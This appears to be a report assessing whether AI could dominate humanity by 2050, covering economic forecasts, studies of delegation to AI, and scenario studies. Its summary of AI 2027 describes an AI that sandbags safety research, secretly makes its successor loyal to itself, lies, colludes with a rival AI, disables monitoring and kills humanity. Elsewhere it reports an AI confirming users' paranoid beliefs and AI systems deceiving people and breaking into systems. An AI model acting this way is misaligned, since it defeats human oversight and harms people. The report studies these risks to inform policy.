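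The models can all help estimate when sufficiently capable systems will exist, which is the first condition for AI to dominate humanity by 2050, but not whether those systems would gain power over people. Their inputs are chips, algorithms, test scores and working hours, none of which determine who commands an army or whether a minister can overrule an AI adviser. Even if a company wrote software 20 times as fast, at an uplift of 20, its managers might still decide what to write.

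## How much work and decision-making may pass to AI

People could gradually lose influence if employers needed fewer workers and if people left more important decisions to machines. Economists have forecast changes in work as far ahead as 2050. The evidence about decisions is newer, and much of it comes from AI companies' records of how people use their products.

### Economists' forecasts for 2050

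*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public on how AI would affect the US economy. The AI experts worked at AI companies or studied AI policy at think tanks. The survey took participants eight hours on average and closed in February 2026. The researchers came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities.

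Participants first gave overall forecasts and then new ones that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. As in LEAP, rapid progress meant that AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. These were the median forecasts for 2050:

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid progress | AI experts, rapid progress |
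|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |

The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of only 14%. Even assuming it happens, they forecast growth of 3.5% a year, slightly slower than the American average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. That would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. They also expected median household income to reach $100,000 a year after inflation, compared with about $81,000 in 2023. No group forecast growth close to the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

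The share of adults who work or look for work falls in every forecast, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part in this by comparing the economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In 2050, the two forecasts differ by about four percentage points, or roughly 10 million people. Under rapid progress, the AI experts expected much faster economic growth than the economists did, but almost the same share of adults in the workforce.

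The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts are. When the researchers combined the economists' individual forecasts for rapid progress, they found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the workforce by 2050. That would be an unprecedented decline, with tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those who didn't, though correcting for experience and location made little difference to the results. The survey's prominent display of historical data next to the questions may matter more. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could have kept the forecasts too close to past values.

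### Why very capable AI might not transform growth

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasise. The economists also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030 but a weaker one for 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI matches people on cost and reliability by 2030, so even a twenty-year delay in adoption would end by 2050. Economists who still expect 55% of adults to be in the workforce must think some work will be left for people, unless they didn't take the scenario literally. That work may be in care and service jobs, which they expect to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% under rapid progress, while factory work and skilled trades shrink.

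Economic models of AI differ mainly in whether they include tasks that still need people, which become bottlenecks. Suppose AI does half of all work instantly and for free, and everyone moves to the other half. Each hour of human work then supports twice as much output, but improving AI further adds nothing, because production has to wait for people. Spread over 25 years, that doubling is growth of only 2.8% a year.

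If AI took over 90% of work in the same way, output per hour could rise tenfold over 25 years, or 9.6% a year. At 99%, it could rise a hundredfold, or 20% a year. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output by about 700 over the same period, so people could do only about 1/700 of the work. This calculation ignores other sources of growth and assumes that people want more of everything, but it shows why the last few tasks matter so much. Two economists who agree that AI will do "nearly everything" can expect very different growth rates if one means 90% and the other 99.9%.

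Bottlenecks would also protect people's influence. If hospitals couldn't run without nurses, nurses could still strike, and their pay might rise as everything else became cheaper. This protection would be weaker if the remaining tasks needed only a few people, or if almost anyone could do them.

In models of full substitution, machines can do every task, including building more machines. An economy that relies on human workers can't double its output just by doubling its machines, because there aren't enough people to run them. If machines do all the work, doubling them roughly doubles output, and the extra output can be used to build more machines. If they also do the research, each doubling may come sooner than the last.

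Suppose an economy takes 10 years to double, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 50 years, because 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50. No real economy can become infinitely large, so energy, raw materials, regulation or something else would eventually have to slow the growth, though this calculation doesn't show when.

Karger and colleagues summarise estimates from both kinds of model. Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He argued that most tasks AI could affect are either of low value or ones it can't yet do reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse,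 unless governments redistribute the gains. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, despite Erdil's long timelines, saw roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI could replace human labour broadly.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu was describing AI that exists or soon will, and Korinek was describing machines that can do everything. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their economists. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario made up about 40% of the variation in forecasts of workforce participation for 2050, and disagreement about which scenario was likely only 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

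That result depends on economists having pictured the same thing when they read the rapid scenario. If one imagined software that still needs supervision and another imagined a complete replacement for office workers, the calculation would count the difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the economists' written reasons described broadly similar kinds of AI.

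### Jobs and pay in 2026

AI companies have warned of much faster change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, whereas the median economist expected 6% in 2030 even with rapid AI progress. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios Anthropic has since outlined for three levels of disruption to the US job market. The scenarios don't show how likely Anthropic thinks such job losses are.

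US unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). But the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, while the labour force shrank by 1 million, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The number of people in work therefore hardly changed. An economist quoted by Carbonaro points to an ageing workforce and lower immigration, so low unemployment is only weak evidence that AI isn't replacing people.

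AI may instead be reducing hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. It attributes the gap to weaker hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. The missing jobs amount to less than 1% of the labour force. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued, although many companies hired too many people just after the pandemic and have cut back since.

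The evidence is clearer for young people. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Earlier research that Karger and colleagues cite found a similar problem among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. But a Danish study found a similar decline that was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. Some of the decline may therefore have another cause, such as weak demand for the work these people do.

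If AI were replacing a large part of the workforce, output per hour should be rising quickly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that it grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, slower than the 1.9% that Karger and colleagues used as their starting point. This is not the rapid growth that models of full substitution predict, although one quarter proves little.

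Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share of income as about 60% of US output and fairly steady for over a century. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, by an official measure covering most businesses, the share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It had been 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The 2026 figure is already below the 54.3% that the economists in the survey expected for 2030, and close to the 52% they expected with rapid AI progress, assuming that they used the same measure.

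AI can't have caused most of this fall. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001, more than twenty years before ChatGPT. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the recent fall came largely from ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6% for the third quarter, but it uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, so this doesn't mean labour's share dropped three points over the summer.

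The decline in workers' share of output matters for gradual disempowerment even if AI didn't cause it, because it suggests that the economy was becoming less dependent on workers before AI could do much office work. Daco sees no reason for the share to stop falling at 50%. Still, if it were 45% in 2050, as the economists forecast under rapid progress, workers would receive nearly half of output and governments would have many wages to tax.

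### Who makes the decisions

Employment is also a poor measure of who is in charge. In 2050 most American adults might still have jobs, largely in care and services, while AI decided what companies produced and how ministries spent their budgets. People often use "handing over control" to mean three different things, which need to be separated when assessing evidence about decisions.

Handing work and decisions to AI would amount to domination only if people gave up authority they couldn't practically take back, and only if this happened in most of the areas that matter. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer, and then decides, is using advice. A company that lets AI answer its customers' emails has delegated a task, but it could hire people to do it again next month. A government that can't collect taxes without AI, because no one understands the system any more, has given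 up authority that it can't practically take back.

In 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether the AI systems of 2035 would be designed to let people easily control most technology-aided decisions in their lives. Of those who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The organisers invited people they considered knowledgeable rather than sampling experts at random, so the percentages describe only the respondents. The question was also about how easily people could stay in control, so someone who expected confusing privacy settings could answer no without expecting AI to run the government.

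### People who hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had an AI model rate the conversations for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really their own, or leave an important personal decision to the AI.

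Severe cases of each were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was the risk of severely distorted beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. For example, Claude repeatedly told some users they were right to suspect that relatives or intelligence services were plotting against them. In other conversations, it wrote series of romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to copy them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

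Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software. People therefore seem most likely to hand over their judgement on questions where their own values should matter most.

These rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" case could easily have been rated "severe". They also usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. They found signs in only 0.018% of conversations that a user had acted against their own values, and they consider such figures a lower bound because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

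Rare problems can still affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases. Users gave the more worrying conversations better ratings than average, so a company that trained its AI to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse. The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were leaving ratings.

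Almost all of this is advice or help with personal tasks. A person who has let Claude write every message to a partner can stop at any time, though they can't take back the messages already sent. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such use could lead to gradual disempowerment if people working with AI outcompete people working alone and produce work that reflects human values less and less. Their study doesn't test this, because it covers individual conversations, not the institutions where the users work. They mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but members who do so still hold the power to vote.

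### Tasks that people delegate to agents

People delegate more when they use agents, which can run programs, send messages and change files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is usually easy.

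Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where their involvement would probably matter more, perhaps because nobody wants to approve hundreds of separate steps. Anthropic also found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong, which is still a form of control.

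Even the 73% may overstate how much people decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that on several plans an automated check now replaces those requests by default. Approving nearly everything is not necessarily careless, since most requests were probably harmless, but it puts users in much the same position as the bank's loan officers who could overrule their software and never do.

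All these figures come from one company, which used its own AI to classify the actions and could see only part of its customers' systems. It may have missed people who checked an agent's work later, or counted supervisors who weren't paying attention. The data cover actions by agents, so they are also of little use for judging how much authority a ministry or an army has handed over to AI.

### Authority that people can't take back

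None of these studies found people permanently giving up authority, but they weren't designed to detect it. An irreversible action is different from a permanent loss of authority. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend but which hardly changes who runs the company. A government could lose authority through decisions that were each easy to reverse. It could repeal any law that AI had drafted, but that power would be of little use if no official could write a replacement.

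A better test would measure how long an organisation could keep working with its AI switched off, how long it would need to train people to take over, and how both times change from year to year.

The weak job market for graduates matters beyond the jobs lost because it could leave too few people trained to check AI's work. Companies that stop hiring beginners save money now and still have experienced staff to do the checking. But a 45-year-old able to overrule an AI system in 2046 would normally start learning the job around now. The graduate figures are at most an early warning of this shortage, because they cover only the start of a career and Denmark's experience leaves AI's role in the weak job market in doubt.

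## Scenario studies

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, which people use to explore consequences. Those who write scenarios of AI domination by 2050 try to explain how it would happen, which a probability estimate leaves out: which systems would gain authority, who would notice, and why nobody would stop them. Readers often treat a scenario as a forecast, although it has no probability of its own.

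### Four ways to write a scenario

The most direct way to build a scenario is to start from the present and work forward step by step. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then what would follow from it, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. This method is good for finding gaps in an argument, because a writer who claims that "the AI gains power" has to specify which system gets access to what, and when.

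Planners need to test a policy against several possible futures. They usually create these by picking a few important factors that nobody can predict and combining them in different ways.

Backcasting starts with a desired outcome and works back to the decisions that would lead to it. It can show that a goal requires action much sooner than expected, but not how likely people are to act.

In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles such as a president, the head of an AI company and the Chinese government, and respond to one another's moves. They often react in ways that a single writer wouldn't have thought of. But they know it is a game and face no real consequences for playing badly. Many projects combine these methods. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, for example, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

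### Two uncertainties and four futures

Suppose a government wants to prepare for AI's effect on who holds power in 2050. Its planners list the factors that could matter, such as wars, chip supplies and public opinion, and keep the two that seem both important and hard to predict: how fast AI improves and how well people can control it.

They then choose two clearly different values for each. Progress is fast if AI matches the best people at nearly everything by 2035, and slow if much important work still needs people in 2050. Control is strong if people can see what AI systems are doing and reliably correct them, and weak if they can't. This gives four combinations.

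| Progress | Human control | What the world might look like in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Strong | Very capable AI obeys its owners, so a few people could rule everyone else |
| Fast | Weak | AI systems with unintended goals have taken over before anyone could correct them |
| Slow | Strong | AI is a normal technology, and people decide what to use it for |
| Slow | Weak | Companies and ministries depend on systems that they can no longer check or replace |

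The planners write a short history of each future and test the same policies in all four. A law that made AI strictly obey its owner would guard against an AI takeover but help a would-be dictator. Requiring every ministry to work without AI for one week a year would do little to prevent a sudden takeover but a lot to prevent gradual dependence on AI.

The four futures needn't be equally likely, and the method doesn't supply probabilities, so a forecaster has to estimate them. The two factors also affect each other, because fast progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI. For example, a forecaster might give fast progress a 50% chance, and think control has a 60% chance of being weak if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. The four futures, in the order of the table, would then have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 35% and 15%.

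### *AI 2027* and its two endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses AI mainly to speed up its own research, so each model helps to build the next. China steals the Agent-2 model in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain develops AI that programs better than its best engineers. The company also lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, which makes them more capable but leaves people unable to read their reasoning.

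By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 doesn't share its makers' aims, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and often failed to distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. It secretly plans to make the next model loyal to itself.

OpenBrain's staff find evidence of this, but it is inconclusive. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that scan its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover, but these tools sometimes raise false alarms. A whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and the government and OpenBrain set up a joint oversight committee. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two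 months behind.

In the takeover ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful, and officials give it more freedom because its advice is excellent. China offers large concessions for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could plausibly have kept control.

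In the scenario, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree in 2028 to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own country's military to build robot factories as fast as possible. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. Once there are enough robots for the AI to do without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In this scenario, AI dominates humanity well before anyone dies. By mid-2028 officials still approve the important decisions, but they almost always do what Agent-5 recommends, and the system that monitors it no longer works. Most people are delighted, because the economy is booming and new medicines arrive every week.

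In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then isolates older copies and asks each the same questions. Their lies contradict one another, so the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The researchers use it to develop better training methods and then more capable models that share their aims.

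The problem in this outcome is instead that AI concentrates power in a small committee. The president has merged the leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, which now has half the world's computing power for AI. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials controls OpenBrain, and the resulting superintelligence obeys them. All the members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for one of them to plot against the rest, but people outside the committee have no comparable protection.

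The vote separates the two endings, but the decision in March to give up readable reasoning matters at least as much. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that if the AI that automates research still thinks mostly in English, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". With readable reasoning, the committee might have had proof instead of worrying signs. OpenBrain had also put Agent-4, the system under suspicion, in charge of its computer security.

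One common objection, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion, is that no AI could talk so many people into giving it power. "AI 2027" argues that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that it is safe. That is plausible for the early steps, when Agent-5 offers officials money and an advantage over China, but less convincing for the later ones, when generals have to give up their own control of weapons.

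### How the scenario has held up

The title misled many readers about what the writers expected. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI will probably arrive later.

The writers also use the scenario to make forecasts. They compare it with what has happened, estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, and adjust the rest of the timeline to match. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. The figure depended on how they combined the results. An average that counted all 15 predictions equally, seven of which were about computing power, gave 75%.

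By August 2026 their estimate had risen to roughly 70–90%. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, AI would be able to take over all of a leading company's programming in mid-2027.

The scenario also got several things wrong. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leading American companies were about zero to two months apart. China hadn't merged its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026, as it does in the story. AI companies' security was probably worse than predicted, and AI had sped up research less than the writers had thought when they published. They called public attention their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen showed hardly any increase. But they suspect the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them a much bigger public issue than a year before.

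The error about OpenBrain's lead matters most for the plot. A company that is months ahead can devote a month to safety and stay ahead, but a company whose rivals are a month behind would lose its lead by doing so. In January 2026 the group published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which two American rivals are each one month behind OpenBrain.

A good grade so far is evidence about the speed of AI progress and little else. The writers based the story up to 2026 largely on extending existing trends, but compared the later part to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. A reader of the February grading pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model has the right goals until something goes badly wrong. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has the same limitation. It correctly predicted $100 million training runs and limits on chip exports more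 than a year before ChatGPT, but neither prediction concerned what AI systems would do with power.

### *AI 2040*, a plan written as a story

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which things go well. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country acts in its own interest, including by trying to cheat. The scenario is therefore close to backcasting, with some realistic opponents.

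In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if no one intervened. After several frightening advances in the late 2020s, the American government concludes that it can't slow down alone without letting China overtake it, so it proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it shares some of the fears and partly because it is behind and would prefer parity.

Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' high power use, and expect to find 98.5% of them. The chips go to data centres where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should also be open about "everything but the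 model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

Companies continue to develop AI, but only up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans. The main job of these AI systems is to find out how to build more capable AI that people can trust. They work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. Other AI systems watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

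This slowdown would still transform daily life. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Everyone gets a payment that is linked to the amount of computing power and rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Such fast growth could break the agreement. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of 1.25 each year, or about 9 over ten years. The two countries therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that both can monitor.

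The plan assumes the agreement will eventually fail, so it doesn't stop AI permanently. Russia, for example, suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find could also produce dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade, and better technology will keep making such AI cheaper to train.

People keep control in Plan A because the two countries put nearly all the chips under inspection before AI becomes too capable to contain. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes similar talks in December 2027. Engineers on both sides think inspection could work, but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and the talks produce nothing. Plan A assumes that the talks start earlier and the politics go better.

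In the story, people deliberately hand over some control around 2040, once they are very sure that AI shares their aims. AI gets the final say over nuclear weapons and can block a coup, while human leaders still run everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long.

Whether this would count as domination depends on how much power the AI systems gained and whether people could take it back. If an AI can only refuse to launch missiles, people still decide nearly everything else. But superintelligences that advise every government on humanity's future might decide much more, and no government could safely overrule one that controlled its nuclear weapons. Someone who wants people to stay in charge permanently might think Plan A succeeds until 2040 and fails after that.

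| Storyline | Deciding step | Who has power at the end |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, takeover | A committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself | AI, which then kills everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The committee shuts Agent-4 down and returns to AI whose reasoning people can read | A committee of 10 to 20 people |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | The United States and China put almost all AI chips under joint inspection | Governments until about 2040, then governments and AI |

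Some readers doubt that the plan is politically realistic. One commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement that the plan assumes that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence. The same reader asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given that it has the legal powers to do so and the companies are unpopular.

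Other critics think the plan is wrong to focus on controlling chips. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one argued that researchers could discover a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make chip inspections useless, and wanted to stop researchers from sharing new methods. Defenders answered that the plan already tries to slow such research, that most improvements in algorithms need a lot of computing power, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of such an efficient method, each could secretly use it. The AI Futures Project also describes a longer pause, called Plan S, which one of its writers conceded "might even be better than Plan A".

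### Scenario sets from governments and institutes

Public bodies usually prefer several short scenarios to one long story. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, developed *Advanced AI Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG listed 25 factors and kept nine that were important and fairly independent of one another. These included whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether the United States, China and the European Union sign a binding agreement. Each factor had to be either true or false, which gives 512 (2⁹) combinations.

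The researchers then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research. Ruling out one pairing of two factors like this removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They sorted the rest into about ten types. The UK government used the same general method for its scenarios of AI in 2030.

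CFG's work covers loss of control through a factor called scalable alignment, which is true if someone knows how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the AI's work. The researchers treated this factor as less important if AI can't speed up AI research, and they set aside the combination in which AI can't do that and no one knows how to align it. This makes sense for a sudden takeover, but it also removes a future close to the slow, weakly controlled one in the four-part example, in which people come to depend on AI they can't check. In one storyline the researchers did write, investors lose interest and companies adopt AI slowly because it needs security reviews and staff training.

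The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, covers loss of control more directly. In March 2025, it held a one-day workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five futures for 2030, based on the pace of AI progress, how well people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier.

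| Future in 2030 | What exists | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI much like today's, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI below human level, mostly controllable | Gradual disempowerment |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
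| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction or permanent loss of power |

The simpler example left out the number of developers, which matters when progress is fast and control is strong. That combination could lead to a war between rival powers or a dictatorship by one of them, and these need different precautions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend arms control to prevent war, and checks on individual leaders, companies and countries to prevent dictatorship. To avoid a future with rogue AI, they want governments to stop anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been found tolerable through a legitimate process.

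The organisers chose these five futures to draw attention to neglected risks. Four of them involve dangers well beyond misuse, but this doesn't mean the organisers thought such a future was 80% likely. CFG similarly left out a world in which powerful AI is freely available and nobody misuses it on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because policymakers would learn more from a scenario with misuse.

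These projects cover only the next few years, except for Plan A, which continues to 2040 but assumes an agreement that may never happen. A few years is long enough for a sudden takeover if AI progress is fast, but gradual disempowerment would hardly have started by 2030. None of the projects follows a world of slow progress and growing dependence on AI through to 2050.

### Detail, probability and influence

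Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although relations could also have broken off for other reasons.

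*AI 2027* contains hundreds of such details. If the theft of Agent-2, the leak to the press, the joint committee and the vote to continue each had a 50% chance given the earlier events, the chance of all four would be about 6%, and the story's other details would lower it further. But a takeover doesn't require a theft or a leak, so the tiny probability of this exact story is a poor guide to the probability of a takeover. It helps to separate the details that the outcome depends on, such as Agent-4's hidden aims, from those that only make the story vivid.

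A scenario also omits everything its writers didn't imagine. The committee might have deadlocked, or a court might have ordered OpenBrain to stop, but the takeover and slowdown endings can seem like the only possibilities because both follow from the same vote.

Publishing a scenario can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which started as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. Chip companies then used it to plan their research, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Millions of people read the 2025 scenario, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Its writers say they hope it doesn't come true. A reader might conclude that the two countries need an agreement, or that America must win the race at any cost, which is roughly what American leaders believe in the takeover ending.

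Scenarios are hard to judge afterwards because they can change what people do. If a government read about Agent-4 and required AI to reason in readable English, and no takeover followed, it would be unclear whether the scenario was wrong or the warning had worked.

### Whether planners need probabilities

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that governments can use scenarios without agreeing how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about its probability. They recommend that governments treat AI forecasts the same way and focus on futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for.

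Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Others depend on the date, so governments should decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. The RAND team suggests two possible signs: AI completes several-week software projects by itself, or it automates more than half of AI research. AI may already have reached the first milestone for projects whose results are easy to check. The team also warns against responding automatically to such signs, since AI has passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change much.

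Governments can't prepare for every scenario, so they need at least rough probabilities. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The measure is worth the money only if the chance of disaster without it is more than 2%. An official who thinks the chance is 0.5% should reject the measure, and one who thinks it is 5% should accept it, even if both find the same scenario plausible. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a judgement about its probability, but a vaguer one.

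Sarma and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that almost any amount of spending can look justified next to a large enough catastrophe, and that badly designed rules could protect big companies from competitors or block useful research. They also note that an official can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a particular decision would change that probability, and they want forecasters to estimate how outcomes would differ under different policies.

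Scenarios can help choose those questions. Besides asking for the chance of a takeover by 2050, a government could ask how much that chance would fall if every leading company had to keep its models' reasoning readable. It could also ask how likely China would be to accept chip inspections in 2028 compared with 2032.

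## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems seeking power

The argument that AI could seize power depends on AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them, coordinating with one another, deceiving people and breaking into computer systems. In 2026 researchers documented all of these behaviors in real systems that nobody had designed to misbehave. They didn't find a system that was trying to rule people, or one that kept what it had taken once people tried to take it back.

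### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and gave each a program to break into using one specified flaw. An agent proved success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that the specified flaw is useless in 30–40% of the programs, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

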